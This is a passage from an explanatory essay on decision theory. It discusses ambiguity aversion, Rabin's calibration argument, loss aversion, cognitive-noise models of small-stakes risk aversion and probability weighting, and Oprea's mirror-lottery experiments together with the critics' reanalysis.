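Their theorem also assumes the usual axioms, except that mixing two options with a third must preserve their subjective ranking only when the third has known chances. Under these assumptions, the two conditions hold exactly when one set of probabilities and one utility function represent both preferences. An option is objectively at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The subjective preference ranks options by their lowest expected utility across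 the set. In the urn, she cannot prove that black is as good as red, or that "red or yellow" is as good as "black or yellow", so Caution favours the known chance in both choices.

Consistency is hard to object to, but Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a much more demanding assumption. A person who follows Caution takes a known 10% chance of a prize over an unknown chance between 9% and 90%. If she drops Caution, her choices may rest on a smaller set of probabilities, or on a single one. Someone who treats black and yellow as equally likely, and is therefore indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices, also satisfies Consistency. A cautious person can therefore use the theorem to defend her choices, but it gives no one else a reason to copy them.

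In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue, against Savage's followers, that settling on an arbitrary probability can be less rational than admitting ignorance. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine for newborns that will prevent some deaths but may cause others, without knowing either probability. She would have trouble defending her decision to bereaved parents if it rested on a figure she had picked only to satisfy the axioms. The axioms also permit beliefs that defy the evidence, such as complete certainty that smoking is harmless. Gilboa and his coauthors conclude that rationality requires both consistency and justified beliefs, and that when the two conflict, there may be no perfectly rational choice.

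This argument is stronger for the vaccine than for the urn. With the urn, the chooser knows nothing that favours black over yellow, so a probability of 1/3 for each is less arbitrary than a guess about an untested vaccine. Gilboa and his co-authors themselves find Savage's axioms more compelling when a problem comes with a natural list of possible states, as the urn does with its three colours.

### Whether one set of probabilities justifies all the valuations

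A person could defend almost any single choice if she could invent a new set of probabilities each time. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, therefore ask whether one set can justify all of her valuations together. She states a certainty equivalent, measured in utility, for every bet. Her valuations pass the test if one set of probabilities gives every bet a worst-case value equal to its stated certainty equivalent.

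In their example, a fund manager faces two possible long-run effects of global warming. One investment pays 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, another pays 0 and 1, and a third pays 0.4 in both. She picks the third and values all of them at 0.4. No single probability can justify this, because one of the two cases must have a probability of at least 1/2, which gives one of the risky investments an expected value of at least 0.5. But if she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for the first case, the lowest expected value of each investment is 0.4.

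A sceptic can check her figures without guessing her beliefs. He wins if he finds a portfolio whose stated value is higher than what it pays in every case. If she claims to have a single probability, he may buy and sell short as he likes. Suppose he buys the third investment and sells short half of each of the other two. By her figures this portfolio is worth 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but it pays 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in either case, so no single probability justifies her figures. If she claims a set of probabilities, he may sell short only one investment, which rules out this portfolio because it shorts two. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that one set justifies her valuations exactly when the sceptic has no permitted winning portfolio.

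The test does rule out some valuations of Ellsberg's bets. Suppose a man values black at 0.4, yellow at 0.4 and "black or yellow" at 2/3. The sceptic buys the first two bets and sells the third. By the man's valuations this portfolio is worth about 0.13, but it pays nothing whichever ball comes up. If he had valued black and yellow at 0.2 each, he would have passed the test. The test therefore allows pessimism about both colours but not optimism about both, so it cannot justify seeking out unknown probabilities.

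Gilboa and Samuelson would like pension funds and governments to pass such a test before they make large decisions. They acknowledge that the test does not check whether the beliefs are plausible, so some set of probabilities would justify even a preemptive strike on Mars.

### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look much worse when decisions come in stages. Suppose a woman whose set of probabilities includes every possible split between black and yellow must choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow.

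1. Without the information she takes "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 to her, over "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3.
2. If she learns that the ball is yellow, she wins whatever she chooses.
3. If she learns that it is not yellow, it must be red or black. She updates every probability in her set. The chance of red now runs from 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, to 1, if none are. Red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so she bets on red.

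Listening therefore leaves her with "red or yellow", the bet she liked less at the start. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information, and if her utility is proportional to money, she will pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing it. She could instead resolve to stay with black, but then, as in the staged version of Allais's problem, she would have to turn down a bet she had come to prefer.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would consider such behaviour absurd, and that a person who sees where her choices lead should change them. They explain the choices as a misapplied rule of thumb. In daily life the person who offers a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown chances. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody is manipulating the odds.

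Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these oddities are trade-offs and not mistakes. A theory of choice in stages might have three attractive features:

- At each stage, the person's preferences depend only on what can still happen.
- She carries out the plan she thought best at the beginning.
- She may have any attitude to ambiguity.

The first two together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's rule for updating, so anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices must give up part of one of them. Some economists restrict the third feature instead, allowing only sets of probabilities under which plans and later choices agree. Under this restriction, a woman in the example who would bet on red after hearing "not yellow" must prefer "red or yellow" from the start, so she cannot make the second of Ellsberg's choices.

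Siniscalchi also denies that the woman dislikes information. If she could commit herself to black, hearing the news would not hurt her, since she would win in the same cases as before. Her problem is that she cannot bind herself. This is a fair description, but her own attitude to ambiguity creates the need for commitment. If she pays $3.33, she ends up worse off for every colour of ball than if she had listened and stayed with black. That counts against her only if she could really have chosen a plan she knew she would abandon, which is also disputed when Allais's problem comes in stages.

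Siniscalchi wants theorists to judge only the preferences a person keeps after she has had a chance to rethink them. He insists that these be transitive and avoid dominated options. Beyond that, if she sees the example and is not embarrassed by her choices, he thinks critics who would be embarrassed are reporting their own tastes. On this view, which is close to the reflective test, the force of the objection depends on how many people would revise their choices after seeing the example.

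In a reply in the same journal issue, the economist Klaus Nehring proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, which hold up across the probabilities she considers possible, rather than for avoiding ambiguity as such. Robust choices depend on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. He considers ambiguity aversion "semi-rational" if we insist on consistency anyway.

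### Trouble with two-stage lotteries

Halevy's experiment was designed to find out whether people who avoid the unknown urn also go wrong when they know all the probabilities. His 142 subjects priced bets on four urns of ten balls:

- **Urn 1:** five red and five black balls.
- **Urn 2:** an unknown mixture.
- **Urn 3:** a ticket drawn from 0 to 10 sets the number of red balls.
- **Urn 4:** all red or all black, with equal chances.

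Urns 3 and 4 are lotteries in two stages. Multiplying out the stages gives a 50% chance of winning in both, the same as in urn 1. The average prices were nevertheless lower:

| | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 prize (104 subjects) | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 prize (38 subjects) | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

Only 23 subjects gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and 22 of them also gave that price to the unknown urn. Among the other 119, only six priced the unknown urn the same as urn 1. In its standard form, the multiple-prior model describes a person who handles known probabilities correctly and marks down only the unknown urn. One subject in 142 fitted that description. (Versions of the model that start without any known probabilities make no prediction about urns 3 and 4, so this result does not count against them.)

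Halevy found that about 70% of the subjects followed one of two other patterns, in roughly equal numbers. The first fits a theory by the economist Uzi Segal, in which people treat an unknown urn as a two-stage lottery and apply rank-dependent weights to each stage separately. If the prize has a utility of 1, the person from the Allais section who squares probabilities values urn 1 at 0.5² = 0.25. She values urn 4 the same, since all its risk comes in the first stage. For urn 3, she squares the chance of winning for each possible number of red balls, then weights those values by rank again, which gives only 0.17. If she imagines the unknown urn as something like urn 3, she will avoid it even without having a set of probabilities.

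People with the second pattern liked urn 1 best and urn 4 least, with urn 3 in between. Halevy and the economist Vincent Feltkamp had suggested that such people follow a rule that suits repeated bets. Suppose a person bets on the same colour in two draws, replacing the ball after the first. She has a 25% chance of losing both times with urn 1, 35% with urn 3 and 50% with urn 4. Her average winnings are the same with each urn, so if she dislikes risk she should prefer urn 1, the known urn. The rule is reasonable for a series of draws but gives no reason to pay more when there is only one. Like the rule of thumb suggested by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, it would therefore explain the choice in the experiment but not justify it.

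These results make ambiguity aversion look more like an error, because many people who learned that urn 3 offers a 50% chance would presumably want to change their price. The subjects' education is further evidence for this view. In the $20 round, 40% of those who had taken an advanced mathematics course priced every urn at exactly $10, compared with 6% of the rest, though with only 38 subjects that is a handful of people. The link between answers on the two-stage urns and the unknown urn may also be strong partly because the method required prices to match almost exactly. Someone whose answers vary by a few cents from one question to the next will fail to match on both, whatever she thinks of ambiguity.

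Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido repeated the comparison in 2015 with a different design. They also found that people who reduced two-stage lotteries correctly were more often neutral towards ambiguity, but the link was weaker than the one Halevy found, and weaker still among subjects with more quantitative training. So some people avoid unknown probabilities even though they can do the multiplication, and their reason cannot be a mistake in calculation.

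## Turning down small favourable bets: loss aversion and imprecise perception

Many people turn down a fair coin flip that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, even though the bet gains $5 on average. They know the probabilities, so they are not avoiding ambiguity. Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000) that the textbook explanation cannot be right. It holds that their utility function is concave, so winning $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. But an expected utility maximiser who refused this bet at every level of wealth would also refuse a fair coin flip that could lose $1,000, however much it could win.

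### Why concave utility cannot explain the refusal

Economists usually apply expected utility to a person's total wealth. A woman with $50,000 who considers the coin flip is choosing between keeping $50,000 and an even chance of $49,900 or $50,110. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, she will accept the bet if heads pays more than $100.10. Her utility function is almost a straight line over such a small range, so she hardly minds the risk.

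To refuse $110, she needs a utility function that bends far more sharply. A companion chapter by Rabin, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), explains why this leads to absurd results. A rough version of the argument goes as follows:

1. If she refuses, the $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. On average, each dollar of the gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as each dollar of the loss.
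2. Her utility function is concave, so a dollar is worth less the richer she is. A dollar when she is $110 richer is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar when she is $100 poorer.
3. Those two points are $210 apart. She refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so every further $210 cuts the value of a dollar to 10/11 of what it was, or less.
4. Let a dollar be worth 1 unit at her present wealth. The next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. However much she wins, the sum never exceeds 210 × 11 = 2,310 units.
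5. In the other direction, the first $210 she loses costs at least 210 units, the next $210 at least 210 × 1.1, and so on. Losing $1,680, which is eight steps, costs about 2,400 units or more.
6. Since 2,400 is more than 2,310, she refuses an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars.

Rabin's theorem uses tighter bounds, which bring the $1,680 down to $1,000. He gives other examples:

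| Someone who always refuses an even chance to … | also refuses an even chance to … |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or win $101 | lose $10,000 or win any sum |
| lose $100 or win $105 | lose $2,000 or win any sum |
| lose $100 or win $110 | lose $1,000 or win any sum |
| lose $1,000 or win $1,050 | lose $20,000 or win any sum |

The argument holds even if she refuses the small bet only at some levels of wealth. Suppose she turns down "lose $100 or win $105" whenever she has less than $350,000, and all we know about her utility above that level is that it never becomes convex. With $340,000, she will refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

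Weakening the independence axiom does not easily avoid the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to non-expected utility theories in general.

### A hundred bets at once

The economist Paul Samuelson came close to the same result in 1963. A colleague had refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but was willing to take a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse one such bet at every level of wealth in a wide enough range must also refuse the hundred. He concluded that his colleague was wrong to accept the hundred, because the colleague was treating a small chance of loss as zero.

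Rabin concludes instead that expected utility theory wrongly explains why people refuse small bets. He writes that "a good lawyer could have you declared legally insane" for turning down the hundred bets, which together gain $5,000 on average and have a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money. The colleague's two choices conflict under expected utility theory. As with Allais's problem, we cannot tell from the conflict alone which choice to change, but here the calculations support accepting the single bet too.

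### Utility over gains and losses

The main reply to Rabin, made by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj in 2006, is that he has refuted only one way of using expected utility theory. As Schechter (2006) summarises it in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise*, the problem arises for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income. The axioms cover how a person should rank lotteries over outcomes, but they allow an outcome to be defined as either "having $50,110" or "winning $110".

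If outcomes are gains and losses, step 3 fails. A woman who refuses the bet when she has $50,000, and again when she has $50,210, shows both times that winning $110 does not make up for losing $100. We can't infer from this how she values winning $10,000, so her refusals don't imply that she would refuse attractive large bets.

This rescues the theory as a description but weakens it as a standard of rationality, because the same final wealth can now have different values depending on how a person reaches it. In a well-known pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, subjects imagined the following:

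- They receive 1,000, then choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing.
- They receive 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

In both problems, people choose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. A substantial majority took the sure amount in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Someone who wants money for what it will buy has no reason to choose differently in the two problems. This is the kind of framing effect that none of Gilboa's students tried to defend. Utility over gains and losses is consistent with the axioms only because it treats 1,500 reached through a gain and 1,500 reached through a loss as different outcomes.

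### Loss aversion

Rabin himself thought the most direct explanation for refusing small bets was loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes gains of the same size. In prospect theory, a value function v takes the place of utility of wealth. It measures each outcome from a reference point, usually what the person has now:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −λ·x^α for a loss of x

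The exponent α makes each further dollar of gain or loss count for less than the one before. The number λ is the coefficient of loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these numbers, winning $110 is worth 62.6 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. (Prospect theory also weights probabilities, but this does not affect the decision if an even chance has the same weight for gains and losses.) The woman refuses the bet unless heads pays at least about $251. If tails costs $1,000, she wants about $2,510 for heads, which is cautious but not absurd.

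Loss aversion also fits the choices of Samuelson's colleague. With α set to 1 for simplicity, a single bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5, so he refuses it. The hundred bets together almost never lose, so he accepts them. But this works only if he judges a bet offered alone without considering other bets, which psychologists call narrow framing. If he were offered one bet a day for a hundred days, he would refuse them all, giving up an average gain of $5,000 that he would accept as a package. Rabin cites two experiments in which people liked a series of bets better the more accurately they saw its combined result.

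Loss aversion might justify refusing the bet. Under Broome's rule for redescribing outcomes, "having $49,900 after losing a bet" may count as a different outcome from "having $49,900" if it is rational to mind the difference. Losing money is unpleasant, and a person may reasonably pay to avoid something unpleasant. But if her loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2, she treats losing $100 as being as bad as a painless drop of $200, so she counts the unpleasantness alone as being as bad as a painless $100 loss. If she would not pay $100 the next morning to be rid of the feeling, she has reason to think she gave it too much weight.

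### How strong loss aversion is

The figure of 2.25 is the median estimate for 25 graduate students at American universities who answered hypothetical questions. Economists still use it in their models of financial markets. To replace it, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) collected 607 estimates from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields for *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. The median was 1.69, and 94% of the estimates were above 1, the point at which losses and gains count equally. The final version (Brown and colleagues, 2024) put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of a study's design made much difference to its estimate.

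Two smaller reviews found lower values. A review of studies of consumers choosing between brands put the coefficient at 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on bets that mix gains and losses, and got 1.31. Even 1.31 is enough to explain the refusal of $110, since with α = 1 she would want $131.

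An average of many estimates does not show that loss aversion is a stable feature of people. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not support a general tendency for losses to weigh more than gains. They argued that the relative weight of losses and gains depends on the context, and that much of what researchers attribute to loss aversion is a preference for leaving things as they are. Refusing a coin flip also leaves things as they are, so either explanation could account for the opening example.

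The coefficient also seems to depend on which bets people see. In 2015 Walasek and Neil Stewart asked groups of people to accept or reject a series of coin flips. When the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss, as in many earlier experiments, people appeared loss averse. When the two were equal the loss aversion disappeared, and when the largest loss was higher it reversed. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that the groups had judged different sets of bets, and found no difference in λ on the bets that all the groups saw. Walasek and his colleagues agreed but pointed out that the groups accepted those shared bets at very different rates. If people had a fixed value function, the groups would have accepted them equally often.

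### Amounts on a noisy scale

A rival explanation starts from how people perceive quantities. If we glance at a cloud of dots, we can tell 10 from 12 about as well as we can tell 100 from 120. Our accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers, as if the mind placed them on a logarithmic scale and blurred each position by the same amount. Similarly, when people remember prices, their typical error is a fixed percentage of the price.

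Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suppose that people use this sense of quantity when they judge a bet intuitively, even if they can repeat the exact figures. The chooser in their model cares only about her average winnings. She chooses between an amount C for certain and a probability p of winning X, and her cognitive noise works as follows.

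Her impression of X is a random number r(X), drawn from a normal distribution with mean log X and standard deviation ν. Her impression of C, r(C), is drawn the same way, with mean log C. A larger ν makes both impressions noisier.

**Correction.** She knows roughly what amounts to expect. The logarithms of the amounts on offer follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An amount that seems unusually large probably seems so partly because noise pushed it up, so her best estimate lies between her impression and a typical amount:

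best estimate of X = k·exp(β·r(X)), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

The constant k is the same for X and C, and β lies between 0 and 1. With no noise, β is 1 and she trusts her impressions completely.

**Decision.** She takes the bet if p times her best estimate of X is more than her best estimate of C. The constant k cancels, and taking logarithms gives the acceptance rule:

r(X) − r(C) > (1/β)·log(1/p)

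The left side varies randomly around log(X/C), so she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same bet. She accepts half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). A fair bet has X/C = 1/p, and 1/β is more than 1, so she needs better than fair odds to accept half the time.

Suppose σ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, so β is 0.8. She can have $20 for certain or an even chance of winning X, so a fair prize would be $40. But $40 seems to her only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large as $20, and half of 1.74 is less than 1. She accepts the fair bet about 11% of the time, and accepts half the time when X is 20 × 2^1.25, or $47.57. If the amounts are a hundred times larger, that prize becomes $4,757. The premium stays the same in percentage terms, so her caution about small bets does not imply absurd caution about large ones, as it does in Rabin's argument.

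The model can fit real choices with modest parameter values. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, subjects could pay five cents for an even chance of a prize. One subject accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents. Khaw and colleagues fit this person's choices with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, which predict acceptance half the time at about 10.5 cents. This value of ν implies less noise than people show when they compare clouds of dots.

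The same rule makes a person take risks to avoid losses. A possible loss of $40 seems less than twice as bad as a sure loss of $20, so she prefers to gamble. This explains the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems, since she perceives the gift and the later gain or loss separately before combining them. On this account, the framing effect is an error by a person who cares only about her final wealth.

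### The bet that could lose $100

This model does not yet explain the refusal described at the start of the section. If she expects gains and losses to be of similar size, she corrects both in the same way, and the $110 gain will usually seem larger than the $100 loss. When ν is 0.1, she accepts the coin flip about three times in four.

Khaw and colleagues produce loss aversion by letting people have different expectations about gains and losses. Someone used to larger losses than gains will adjust a $100 loss upwards and a $110 gain downwards. With β at 0.8 and the same spread for gains and losses, she will refuse this bet more often than not if typical losses are about 1.5 times as large as typical gains. For her to require a $200 gain to risk losing $100, typical losses must be 16 times as large. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether such expectations are reasonable in the experiments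 that found loss aversion.

The experiments on ranges create a further difficulty. By this reasoning, people who had seen larger gains should adjust a given gain upwards and accept more bets. Walasek and Stewart's subjects instead became less willing to accept a given bet when the gains on offer were larger, as though they were comparing it with the better ones.

### Testing the model

Khaw and colleagues tested the simpler case, without losses, on 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize worth one to four times the sure amount. The researchers avoided round numbers so that students would not treat the choices as arithmetic problems. They repeated each choice, in mixed order, to see how often a student accepted the same bet.

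If the model is right, that frequency depends only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The curves for the different sure amounts nearly coincided, except that the curve for $31.40 was somewhat flatter. With no more adjustable parameters, the model also fitted better than standard models in which people maximise a concave utility of their winnings with random error.

In the noise model, risk aversion and randomness in choice both come from ν, so they should go together. A theory that treats risk aversion as a taste and randomness as separate gives no reason to expect this. The students whose choices were more random did tend to be more averse to risk. Another team replicated this and could predict both traits from how precisely people compared clouds of dots. In several studies, people also became more cautious when they had to hold a list of letters or numbers in memory, although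 one study found mainly that their choices became more random.

The model does not easily explain Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 finding that people became more averse to risk as real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars. Khaw and colleagues suggest that diminishing utility of wealth may add to the effect of noise when sums are large. By Rabin's argument, though, a few hundred dollars is too little for diminishing utility to matter much. The two teams' experiments also used different kinds of bet, so the cause remains unclear.

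### When the stakes change the answer

In a second experiment, caution did vary with the stakes. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, had 28 Columbia students use a slider to state what they would pay for each lottery. The prizes ranged from $5.55 to $22.20 and the chances of winning from 5% to 95%, and half the lotteries involved losses. As the prize grew, the students' bids fell as a share of the lottery's average payoff, and they fell most when the chance of winning was small. For a 20% chance, students bid more than the average payoff when the prize was small and less when it was large.

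Khaw and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. When an experimenter offers a sure amount, the chooser perceives it with the same noise as the prize, so she compresses both amounts and only their ratio matters. When she sets the amount herself with a slider, the range is always the same, so she has no particular offer to adjust towards what is typical. She compresses only the prize, so when the prize doubles, her bid less than doubles. The same person can therefore show one attitude to risk when choosing and another when pricing, as in the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, even though she is trying to maximise her average winnings in both tasks.

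The extended model has three kinds of noise, affecting the prize, the probability and the response. It fitted the bids better than five versions of prospect theory, and the data favoured it over the best of these by a factor of more than 17 billion. (Noise about probabilities mattered most, and the next section discusses it.) Khaw and colleagues made this comparison using the bids of a typical subject, built from medians across the group, but individuals varied. The 15 students who priced 640 lotteries seemed to have noisier impressions than the 13 who priced 400, perhaps because they were tired. A theory that treats the value function as a fixed taste does not predict this difference.

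### What noise can justify

If the model is right, the woman who wants $47.57 is using the rule that, given her impressions, earns her the most on average over the range of bets she expects to meet. This justifies her way of deciding without assuming any special dislike of losses or risk.

The rule does not justify each choice she makes. When she can have $20 or an even chance of $45, it leads her to refuse the bet about two times in three. Half of $45 is $22.50, so if she wants only to maximise her average winnings, each refusal costs her $2.50. She could choose better, and her choice is also likely to fail the reflective test once someone writes out the sum. The effort of calculating excuses her only while the stakes are small. Khaw and colleagues accept that numerate people can work out such sums exactly if they take care, and that their model does not cover people who do.

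Imprecise perception can hardly excuse refusing a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, because everyone can see that $110 is more than $100. Someone who sees this and still refuses must have another reason. She may need the $100 for rent this week, which is a good reason to refuse this bet but not the next one after payday. Or she may dislike losing enough to give up the expected gain, in which case she must be willing to give up that gain every time she is offered a small favourable bet.

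## Overvaluing long shots: risk attitudes or errors of calculation?

If people misperceived only amounts of money, they would be cautious about every chance of a gain, however small. But many people who refuse a favourable coin flip also buy lottery tickets, which cost much more than they return on average. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 subjects showed both attitudes, and both reversed when the problems involved losses:

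| | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000 | 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to 5 for certain |
| Losses | 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain | 83% preferred losing 5 for certain to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 |

Tversky and Kahneman later called this the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and they take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. The same person may therefore buy a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, though on average she loses money on both.

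Prospect theory explains the pattern mainly through its weighting function. With the parameter that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992 (σ = 0.61), a 1% chance counts as 5.5%, a 10% chance as 19%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%. Together with their value function, these weights make a 10% chance of $25 worth about $3.70, more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance of $25 worth about $17, less than its average payoff of $22.50.

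In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and a large international team put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often smaller. Each question was a simple choice between two options, so carelessness cannot explain the majorities. But the long shots in these questions were extreme, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

### An imprecise sense of probability

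The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber attribute the pattern to "cognitive uncertainty", a person's doubt about whether she has valued something correctly. In experiments published in 2023, they asked people to value lotteries and then to say how sure they were of each valuation. The less sure people were, the less their valuations responded to the probability, so they overvalued long shots and undervalued likely gains by more. Making the lotteries harder to evaluate made valuations even less responsive. Enke and Graeber suggest that someone who is unsure starts from a mental default, such as treating both outcomes as equally likely, and adjusts only part of the way to the stated probability.

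Suppose a woman starts at 50% and moves only four fifths of the way to the stated probability. She treats 10% as 18% and 90% as 82%, so she values a 10% chance of $25 at $4.50 and a 90% chance at $20.50. These are also the averages in the earlier example of careless answering, where one person in five answers at random and the rest give the exact average payoff. A group of people who adjust too little therefore has the same averages as a group with a few careless members, but the median valuation of the 10% chance is $4.50 in the first group and $2.50 in the second.

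A constant pull towards 50% does not quite give the measured curve, because it would also distort 0% and 100%, which people treat correctly. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, derive the full shape. In their model the mind converts a probability p into an internal signal, F(p), with random noise of standard deviation σ. It then makes the best estimate it can from the signal and from its experience of which probabilities are common. The steeper F is at p, the more precisely the mind can tell p from nearby values. They measure this precision by J(p) = (F′(p)/σ)². When the noise is small, the average error at p is roughly the sum of three effects:

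- **Regression from the boundaries.** Estimates cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%, so near the ends the errors point inward.
- **Repulsion from precise regions.** This equals d/dp[1/J(p)], and it pushes estimates away from probabilities that the mind perceives precisely.
- **Attraction to common values.** This equals (1/J(p))·d/dp[log prior(p)], and it pulls estimates towards probabilities the person has often met.

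The boundary effect cannot be the main cause, because it is strongest near 0 and 100%, where the measured distortion vanishes. Repulsion gives the right shape if precision is highest near the two ends. Suppose people perceive probabilities on the scale F(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), where the distance from 1% to 2% is about fifteen times the distance from 31% to 32%. Noise of a given size then covers more percentage points above 10% than below it, so the upward errors are larger. If all probabilities are equally common, the average error is 2σ²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, a person perceives 10% as 13.6% and 90% as 86.4% on average, and makes no average error at 0%, 50% or 100%.

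Tong and his co-authors fitted the model to 86 people who judged what share of the dots in a cloud were a certain colour, 75 who priced lotteries and 153 who chose between lotteries. Without assuming any particular F, they found that the fitted precision was highest near 0 and 100% in all three tasks. In a new experiment, 26 people judged clouds whose shares of that colour clustered around two values. Their estimates drifted towards those values, as the attraction effect predicts, while their precision stayed highest near 0 and 100%. If the distortion depends on which probabilities a person has recently seen, it is not a fixed taste for risk.

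If this account is right, the estimates are the best available to someone who has only the noisy signal. That is a good defence of a person who glances at a cloud of dots, but a weaker one of someone who reads "10%" on a screen and could use the number itself. A good fit also does not show that lottery prices contain this error. Tong and colleagues put the perceived probability into prospect theory's formula, and a person who saw the probability correctly but liked long shots could produce the same prices. To separate error from taste, experimenters need a task in which a taste for risk cannot affect the answer.

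### Lotteries with the risk removed

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. Under the "mirror" rule, it opened all the boxes, added up the contents and divided by 100, so the same set of boxes paid $22.50 for certain. The boxes, numbers and screens were almost the same, but the mirror involved no risk. Anyone who gives it a value other than $22.50 is making a mistake that can cost her money, whatever her attitude to risk.

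In the main experiment, 184 online subjects valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. Eight of the lotteries offered a gain or loss of $25 at a low or high probability. Subjects worked down a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1, and their valuation was the point at which they switched to the sure amount. They saw either all the lotteries or all the mirrors first.

Subjects showed the fourfold pattern for both lotteries and mirrors, and on average it was 97% as strong for mirrors. The median subject valued a lottery and its mirror the same in every task.

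Oprea also tested loss aversion. If 50 boxes hold a loss of $10 and 50 hold a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so nobody can lose by taking it. But a subject who gives losses one and a half times the weight of gains turns it down. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average payoff with lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 when Oprea counted departures in the direction of prospect theory. About 82% of subjects showed the pattern with mirrors. Only 14% showed it with lotteries alone, which is what we would expect if it came purely from a taste for risk. Three quarters said afterwards that they had used the same or mostly the same strategies for both.

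Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since using four boxes instead of 100 barely changed the results. With university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern became weaker for both lotteries and mirrors. In that group, the pattern was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the valuation problem and instead use a rough rule that sets prices too close to the middle. He concludes that the pattern is largely a mistake, and that governments should not treat it as evidence of what people want.

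The valuations of mirrors are certainly mistakes, and Oprea argues from the correlation that people make the same mistakes with lotteries. His critics have attacked both the data on mirrors and the logic of extending the conclusion to lotteries.

### Did the subjects understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025. Before the main tasks, subjects had answered four questions about a lottery with a 50% chance of $16, and four about its mirror, which always pays $8. One question asked for the chance of receiving $16 from the mirror, which is zero. On Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 75% of the subjects got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of each mirror was at or close to its exact worth, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

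The critics also looked for incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. In Oprea's experiments 21% of subjects gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among subjects who made no mistakes in the quiz, 12.4% did, which is higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies. Simonsohn argues that subjects this confused tell us little about those who produced the original evidence for prospect theory.

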